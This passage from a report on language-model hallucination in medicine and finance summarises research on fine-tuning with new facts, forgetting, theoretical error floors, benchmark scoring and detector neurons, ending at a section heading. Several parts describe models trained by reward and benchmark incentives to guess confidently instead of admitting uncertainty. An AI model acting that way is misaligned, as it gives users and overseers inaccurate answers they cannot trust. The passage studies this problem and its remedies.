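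Wu and colleagues mixed general text and general instructions into both stages to limit forgetting. The training took four weeks on 32 processors.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Touchstone-GPT on the training portions of the datasets in their own benchmark, and about a quarter of the examples were news headlines to classify. Its gains over Qwen's own fine-tuned version of the same base model are largest on tasks it was trained on. It scored 0.70 at picking out names in financial text, compared with 0.29 for Qwen's version. After training on 6,268 questions from the same accounting exam set, it answered 92% of the exam correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's version. On FinEval, a broader exam with only 1,071 training questions, the two models' accuracy was nearly the same (73.5% and 72.4%). Wu and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and in several tasks they marked the answer "unknown"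 as wrong.

Domain training can add knowledge. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes using consultation dialogues and other medical text for both continued pretraining and fine-tuning. It reports that "knowledge injection" raised the model's accuracy on questions about medical facts and concepts from 39% to 60.57%. A score like this doesn't measure the effect on the model's other knowledge.

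### Learning facts the base model did not have

The best-known experiment on this comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, and short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To sort the questions by what the model already knew, they first asked each one in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

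| Category | Most probable answers | Answers with randomness | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
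| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example. When all the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known facts, which the model had always got right before fine-tuning. The new errors on these facts are hallucinations even under Bang and colleagues' narrow definition, since the model had evidently learned the right answers in pretraining.

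A straight line fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Each additional tenth of the training set made up of newly learned unknown facts therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers that were not grounded in what it knew.

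The harm appeared mainly with long training. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at peak accuracy, because the model had learned few of them by then. The study covered only one model.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model on known facts alone.

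They also questioned the earlier explanation that the model simply picks up a habit of guessing, since the names in the new facts shouldn't matter if that were true. They invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names, but by at most 4 points after training on the codes.

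Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar names share space. In simplified form, learning a new fact changes the answer to an old question by

change in an answer's score = learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names.

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because its internal representations of the two names are similar. If a code is used instead of the name Bergadena, its representation overlaps little with Milan's, so the training does little damage to the model's answer for Milan.

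Medicine and finance have many similar names. Many drug names share endings such as "-pril" and "-olol", and the names of one company's funds may differ by a single word. This kind of interference is therefore plausible in both fields, but the experiments with invented names tested only place names.

The mix of new and familiar facts in the training set matters too. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. When every fact of one type in the fine-tuning set was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, even though the other three types were all familiar. The same number of new facts did less harm when the set also contained familiar facts of that type. A specialist dataset that introduces an entirely new kind of fact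 could therefore be riskier than its overall share of new facts suggests.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether this holds for longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on ordinary assistant conversations, varied the share of factual claims that the base model could already recall, and asked for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 51.8% of the model's claims when the base model could recall all the factual claims in training, 39.5% when it could recall half, and 39.1% when it could recall none. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, training on half was about as bad as training on none. The model trained only on recallable claims also declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 for the half-trained mix and 4 for the model trained on none, so its higher score came partly from skipping people it had little information about.

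### The evidence from medicine

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, come closest to testing this in medicine. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 random examples from medical flashcards and a medical wiki, with only three passes through the data, and gave it three of Med-HALT's reasoning tests. For comparison, they trained another copy on 5,000 examples selected to fit the model's existing knowledge. They had the model answer each question ten times and preferred those where its answers agreed with the reference.

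| Med-HALT test, accuracy | Before training | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a suggested answer | 43.3% | 46.2% | 48.2% |
| Recognising a fake question | 74.8% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Choosing "none of the above" | 35.2% | 15.1% | 22.0% |
| Average | 51.1% | 38.2% | 42.2% |

Ordinary exam scores would have hidden most of this damage. After the random examples, accuracy on MedQA fell only from 62.1% to 60.8%.

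Selecting training examples with familiar facts recovered about 4 of the 13 points lost. But selecting examples by an automatic quality score, regardless of what the model knew, recovered 3.6, and Zhong and colleagues' selection also included a quality check. Unfamiliar facts therefore explain only part of the damage, perhaps a small part. The two tests on which the model did much worse both require it to reject every answer offered, which suggests that it had become less likely to do so.

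Zhong and colleagues also ran a small experiment in finance, but it measured only accuracy on a Chinese exam. The fine-tuned models scored within about one percentage point of the original model's 48.4%.

Training examples for summaries may also contain statements that the source doesn't support. Doctors writing discharge instructions often include things they know from outside the patient's record. This is normal practice, but a model trained on such examples learns to add details that the record doesn't contain.

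In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two medical students mark every unsupported detail in 100 doctor-written summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 once on the originals and once on versions without those details. The model trained on the cleaned versions averaged 1.55 hallucinations per summary, compared with 2.60 for the model trained on the originals, and left out no more key facts. Each average covers only 20 summaries, and the counts varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

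GPT-4 showed a similar effect without any fine-tuning. It produced 0.70 hallucinations per summary when its prompt included five original examples, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with none.

### Forgetting, and the loss of "I don't know"

New training changes the same parameters that hold a model's earlier skills, so it can damage those skills. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The loss can affect more than facts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work that found drift in how well models follow instructions and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Both abilities help a model avoid hallucinating.

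Continued pretraining does not always cause much forgetting. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), two small models trained on 400 million tokens of company filings predicted general text as well as before. However, Touchstone-GPT trained on 250 times as much text, and a model that predicts general text well may still fail to abstain when it should. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds low to moderate forgetting in Qwen models after continued pretraining on code or mathematics, with less forgetting in larger models.

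Fine-tuning on a narrow task seems riskier. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that models often lose much of their ability to follow instructions after fine-tuning on data for one medical task. A model with this weakness could well ignore an instruction such as "Use only the patient's record" and add unsupported statements, though this is an inference from those studies.

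Reinforcement learning can weaken abstention more directly. The model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

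In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, but the starting number has been removed from the problem. After standard training, the model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. FinTrust similarly tests financial models with questions that have missing figures.

Fin-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to improve its financial reasoning. It confidently made up information in FinTrust, which is consistent with this training having made it less likely to abstain, but the cause is unknown without the same test on its base model. Shi and colleagues did not test finance or medicine.

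### Filling in familiar patterns

Many fine-tuning examples are short and complete, such as a headline to classify or an exam question with one right option. The wording of the question often suggests the kind of answer. A model could learn to produce the usual answer to such a question without making enough use of the details about the company or patient.

Dang and colleagues found signs of this inside their models by measuring how strongly a model drew on a person's name when it produced a fact about that person. Training on new facts made the model rely less on the name and more on the surrounding words, and the less it relied on the name, the more it hallucinated. The problem spread most easily to questions that shared words with the training examples, even when the questions had a different meaning.

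*PRISM* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Ghosal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on facts it had stored poorly led it to give generic but plausible answers, even when it held the relevant knowledge.

These experiments varied how familiar the facts were but did not test whether short questions about a single document cause the same problem. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one base model on short and long tasks that contain the same facts. *Fin-RATE* reports pattern-based guessing in answers to questions about company filings, but the link between such guessing and short training questions is still an inference for medical and financial models.

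### Remedies and their costs

Developers can change the training answers, the mix of examples or the way the parameters change. The table gives measured effects in general-purpose models.

| Remedy | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown facts with "I don't know" in training (Gekhman and colleagues) | 57% of questions answered wrongly | 22% | correct answers fall from 43% to 36% of questions |
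| Remove claims the base model can't recall (Becker and colleagues) | about 9,000 unsupported claims in the biographies | about 2,000 | supported claims fall from 5,061 to 2,561 |
| Self-distillation (Kaplan and colleagues) | accuracy on known facts falls about 15 points | falls about 2 points | the model learns slightly fewer new facts |
| Train only the attention layers (Kaplan and colleagues) | accuracy on known facts ends at 78% | 93% | the model learns about 1% of the new facts |
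| Make 10% of the problems unanswerable (Shi and colleagues) | 8% of unanswerable word problems refused | 85% | accuracy on school mathematics falls from 90% to 85% |

The "I don't know" labels seem worthwhile for medicine. With a penalty of *w* for each wrong answer, as in the comparison of Models A and B, the model trained the usual way scores 43 − 57*w* and the one trained with the new labels scores about 36 − 22*w*. The second model scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.2.

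Becker and colleagues' method also reduces both errors and coverage. A second model writes five questions about each claim in a training answer, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays only if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. For a specialised model, the claims this removes may be the specialist knowledge that the developers wanted to add. Becker and colleagues did not test the method in specialised fields.

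Self-distillation avoids that problem. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together, with a penalty whenever its predicted probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

total loss = error on the training answers + *λ* × distance from the copy's predictions

Training reduces this total, and *λ* (here 1) sets the weight of the penalty. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty limits changes to its other answers. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 with self-distillation. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between words, limited the fall to 0.9 points. That option suits a developer who wants to teach a format, such as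 the layout of a clinical note, and can supply the facts through retrieval.

Shi and colleagues' remedy needs a further test before clinical use. After training with unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so it didn't test whether the model would wrongly refuse factual questions it could answer.

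The usual defence against forgetting is to mix general data into the specialised training. Wu and colleagues did this for Touchstone-GPT but did not train a version without the general data, so its effect is unknown. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites an experiment by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text prevented forgetting and also improved results on the target task. When the original data is unavailable, a developer can have the model generate substitute examples before the new training begins. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) develops this approach. The order of examples can also help. Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training, which restored the model's attention to names and substantially reduced hallucinations.

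Merging a medical model with a general one can also repair the damage after domain training. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* describes blending the parameters of GatorTronLlama, a clinical model, with those of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The merged models kept their clinical skills and followed instructions better. With as few as 64 training examples, they matched fully fine-tuned models.

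## Rare facts and the incentive to guess

Model merging and careful fine-tuning can preserve what a model has already learned, but many errors concern facts it never learned properly. The usual dose of a common blood pressure drug appears in thousands of documents, but the right dose for a patient with a rare metabolic disease may appear in a single case report. A small company's 2019 restructuring charge may appear only in that year's annual report. Specialists often ask about facts like these. Public training text mostly excludes patient records and brokers' research, and each new guideline or filing makes some older facts obsolete.

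A model can look facts up, but it needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about "MCP". A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Medical abbreviations carry the same risk, since "MS" in a patient's notes can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

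### A floor set by facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a well-trained model will make some factual errors even if its training text contains no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to questions and answers. Both papers deal with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

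Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday in the set. The argument has three steps.

1. **Estimate how much is missing.** Take one statement out at random. The chance that the other 999 do not contain the same birthday is 200/1,000, or 20%. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new birthday statements would concern people the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
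2. **Match the frequencies.** Pretraining rewards a model for giving each kind of text the probability with which it really occurs. A model that does this is calibrated. If it writes birthday statements freely, about 20% of them will therefore concern unfamiliar people.
3. **Count the wrong answers.** The model has no information about these birthdays, and for each person one date is right and 364 are wrong. About 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements will be false.

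In general,

error rate ≥ *s* − *m* − small corrections,

where *s* is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training statements of that type, and *m* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as the possible wrong answers multiply.

The denominator of *s* is the number of statements, not the number of different birthdays. If the other 800 statements repeat 100 birthdays eight times each, the training set contains 300 different birthdays. Two thirds of them appear only once, but *s* is still 20%.

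The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "I don't know", and a model that always does so makes no errors. But that model is no longer calibrated in this sense, because it doesn't produce statements as often as they occur in the training text. So the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The bound also doesn't apply to a model that can look up the answer.

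The bound also doesn't cover answers that follow a rule. A profit margin can be calculated from two figures, so a model that gets it wrong when given both, as some did in FAITH, has failed for another reason. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason why a model must get a fact wrong if it appears many times in training. Models, especially small ones, still make such mistakes, and they also repeat false statements from their training text. All of these errors are in addition to the minimum set by the bound.

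The bound assumes people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, which is its most important limit for a clinician or an analyst. Doctors rarely need help with facts they use every day. If they mostly ask about rare diseases, the error rate on their questions could be far above *s*. Neither paper estimates *s* for medical or financial text, so the 20% is only an illustration.

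### How often a fact must appear, and how much a model can hold

A fact that appears twice in the training data is not counted among the facts seen once, but the model may still not learn it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on repetition. For each question in two general-knowledge datasets, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they would count documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

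BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten training documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Obscure questions might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents for some questions from a training set and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which shows that the documents made a difference.

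Larger models did better with the same number of relevant documents. But extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer well when few documents are relevant. Their study used models from 2022 or earlier, and current ones recall obscure facts far better than this extrapolation suggests. The finding that recall depends on repetition will probably hold up better than the estimate of the size needed.

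A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of information the models could recall. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings instead and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

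These estimates give a rough upper limit:

number of facts ≤ parameters × bits per parameter / bits per fact.

These are the limits for three models from earlier comparisons, assuming a specialist fact takes 50 bits, including the link to the right drug or company.

| Model | Parameters | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 160 million | 80 million |
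| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 1.1 billion | 540 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 27 billion | 13 billion |

A small medical model has less room for medicine than a capacity of 80 million facts suggests, because its base model has already used much of the space for grammar, computer code, films, football and everything else in its pretraining text. When space is short, a model reduces its prediction errors most by storing what comes up often, so rare facts are the most likely to be left out. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that large amounts of useless text in the training data sharply reduced how many useful facts a model stored, although labelling the good documents with the name of their source largely solved this.

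A small specialised model is therefore weakest at recalling rare facts without documents. Continued pretraining can help by showing the model those facts many more times, which is the best argument for training on domain text. QuarkMed's gain on questions about medical facts is consistent with this. However, most developers can't repeat every fact in a field hundreds of times, and Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more.

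### When a guess pays

A missing fact becomes a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Whether it should answer depends on how the answer will be scored. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *w* points, as in the comparison of Models A and B. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*).

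This is above zero when

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a penalty of one third of a point cancels the benefit of random guessing, which is why some human exams use it. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

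Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the field's tests use the top row of this table. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want to rank high on those benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that guess. For example, OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of *w* for each wrong answer, the scores are 24 − 75*w* and 22 − 26*w*, so GPT-5-thinking-mini does better when *w* exceeds about 0.04.

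It is harder to show that benchmarks caused the guessing. Developers don't publish the rewards they use for their leading models, and people who rate answers during training may also encourage guessing by preferring confident replies. Shi and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems supports the general mechanism, though only in small models.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can answer only when it is confident enough. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% sure of an incorrect dose will still give it, even under a 90% confidence threshold. Partial familiarity seems to make this problem worse, since Fan and colleagues found in HalluHard that models tend to abstain on invented items but guess about obscure real ones.

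### A test that penalises guessing

AA-Omniscience, the source of the three formulas in the first section, applies this idea with a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created the benchmark. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed or revised ambiguous ones, and filtered out those that were too easy. One health question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men.

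The models answer from memory, without documents or search. The instructions tell them to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but don't give the size of the penalty. Another model then grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, whose reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, the grades work like this:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
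| "24.8" | correct |
| "25" | partly correct |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | abstained |

The three measures are linked. With all of them in percentage points, and the hallucination rate written as a fraction,

index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

The product on the right is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. This lets us calculate the missing figures for some of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025.

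| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | ≈31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | ≈39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ≈22% | ≈ −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈ −10 |

Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The rest gave more wrong answers than right ones, despite the instruction. GPT-5 answered as many questions correctly as Grok 4 and more than twice as many as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it guessed so often that it scored lower than either. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

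The filtering makes these rates higher than ordinary users would see. Jackson and colleagues checked the questions against models from several companies and kept the set difficult, so it has few questions that every model answers correctly. The questions are all in English, many come from American and British sources, and GPT-5's wording may have favored models from its own family.

### Larger models know more but don't always guess less

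Among the open-weight models, whose sizes are public, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, which agrees with the estimates of storage capacity. The hallucination rate did not fall reliably with size. Jackson and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a hallucination rate of 51%, which scored better on the index than larger and more accurate versions of Kimi K2. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also beat some larger models on the index.

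General ability was also a poor guide to how often a model hallucinated. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's general intelligence ranking but poorly on the Omniscience index, because they hallucinated so often. A hospital that chose a model by its reasoning scores could get one that reasons well but makes up facts.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, because its denominator leaves out correct answers. Model B from the first section got 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstained on 40, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learned 30 of the facts it had abstained on, it would get 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstain on 10. Its hallucination rate would rise to 10/20, or 50%, with no additional mistakes. This is another reason to look at wrong answers as a share of all questions.

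By contrast, Artificial Analysis gives the lowest hallucination rate on the original set, 1%, to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Its name suggests about a billion parameters, too few to hold many obscure facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Evidently, even a tiny model can learn to abstain instead of hallucinating when it doesn't know the answer. But it would be of little use to a doctor unless it had documents to read from.

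### Rates in late 2026

The test changed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also corrected some questions and added new ones. A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version, so a drop in score from the old version to the new one doesn't show that a model got worse.

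Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the autumn in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The most accurate model on that list, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is calculated from its score of 46 on the index, now called the net score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked ≈ in the table are calculated with the formula that links the measures.

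| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *w* points, their scores are about 68 − 22*w* and 59 − 5*w*, so Gemini scores higher when *w* is above about 0.53. Gemini would be safer for unaided recall of drug doses or tax rules, if its results in those subjects resemble its overall ones.

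In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. If Astra's accuracy was around 70%, it answered about 18% of all questions wrongly (59% of the remaining 30%), and about four in five of its attempts were still right.

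GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are both closed models and among the strongest available, but their rates are 59% and 4%, respectively. A model can therefore be strong and closed and still guess. The behavior its developer rewards in training probably matters more, though neither company has published enough to confirm this.

Developers can quickly change a model's tendency to guess. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions. Argon's 4% comes from the new version, but a difference that large can hardly be due to the questions alone, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names lower hallucination as one of the main reasons for that model's higher overall ranking. OpenAI's models are easier to compare because both were tested on the original questions. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial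 Analysis (2026) reported in September, and accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model therefore learned to abstain more often without losing accuracy, unlike the models in the small experiments with "I don't know" labels.

The company's overall ranking now includes a small incentive to abstain. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that knows 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest earns 6 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating, or 11 in total. If it guesses on the rest and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 70%, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it answers every remaining question wrongly, so it earns 7 points in total.

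Other parts of the same ranking encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions worth another 10 points, counts only right answers, so a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall even with its 59% rate. In a separate test of legal work, a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. That rule would suit a clinical note or an investment report, where one invented dose or figure can make the rest unsafe to use.

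### Whether health and finance are worse than other subjects

AA-Omniscience tests the same models on several subjects under the same rules, but its published results by domain mostly compare models within each domain. In the 2025 results, GPT-5.1 did best in business and Grok 4 in health, while Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities. A model could also rank higher in one domain than it did overall, as Grok 4 Fast did by coming seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

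These rankings are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show whether health is harder than law, because Jackson and colleagues scaled the scores separately for each domain, from the worst model to the best. The 600 public questions can't be used for this comparison either, because there are too few for reliable results by domain.

Raw scores would also be hard to compare, because the filtering removed easy questions in every domain. Health could score low because the filter kept harder questions there, even if models know no less about health. A fair comparison would match questions by how often each fact appears in training text, using document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues. Researchers could then tell whether models struggle with medicine itself or whether medical questions concern rarer facts.

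Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that measures how faithfully models summarise articles. An automatic detector estimates how many of each model's summaries contain something the article doesn't support. Since late 2025 the leaderboard has used more than 7,700 articles from fields that include medicine, law and finance, but its main table gives each model only one rate across all fields. It also tests a different skill from recalling facts, since a model can summarise an article faithfully without having stored any of its facts.

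Neither of these two tests establishes that models hallucinate more in medicine and finance as a whole. That common belief may well be true for rare facts, because recall depends strongly on repetition.

### Signs of hallucination inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside the models for differences between subjects. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each produce a number as the model processes text. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of them were enough to predict whether a model was about to hallucinate on general-knowledge questions. If the same neurons predicted hallucination in every subject, a developer could build one detector for all of them.

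In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Using 1,000 questions from each of six fields, they measured how strongly each neuron contributed to the model's processing. For each field, they trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from a small selection of neurons, then tested it on all six.

Vaddi and Vaddi measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The average was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 in a different one. They describe this as a loss of about 28%, but the margin over guessing fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. The table shows the averages for four of the six fields.

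| Trained on | Tested on general knowledge | Tested on finance | Tested on law | Tested on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.617 | 0.582 | 0.604 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.811 | 0.595 | 0.560 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.556 | 0.796 | 0.698 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.542 | 0.722 | 0.802 |

The detectors for law and science partly worked on each other's questions, but some other pairs did worse than chance. In one model, a detector trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it tended to flag the right answers.

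Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has different internal causes in different fields. They favour the explanations that models store each field's knowledge in different places or reason about it in different ways. But the tests also differ in task. The general-knowledge test asks for facts, while the financial one asks the model to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news. A wrong sentiment label is hardly a hallucination in the way an invented revenue figure is. A classifier might also do well on the financial test by learning which label the model tends to get wrong, which would be useless for trivia questions.

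The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same field with a different random start, the two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either had selected. Finding different neurons for different fields is therefore weak evidence that hallucinations in those fields have different causes. The detectors' failure to transfer between fields is stronger evidence, and it means that a detector trained on trivia may not work for a bank. The results are only suggestive for hospitals, because none of the six fields was medicine.

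Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to reduce hallucinations by switching off the selected neurons in three of the models. The hallucination rate within the same field changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Amplifying the neurons made no clear difference either, so they may be useful for detecting guesses but not for preventing them.

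## Long documents, comparisons and retrieval

An analyst who wants to know how a company's debt changed over three years can give a model the company's annual reports, which contain the figures. Clinical questions can often be answered the same way, from a guideline or the patient's record. Recalling rare facts is then no longer the main difficulty, but the model can still mix up companies, patients or years when it reads long texts. If nobody has picked out the right pages, a search program has to find them first.

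### One passage, two companies, several years

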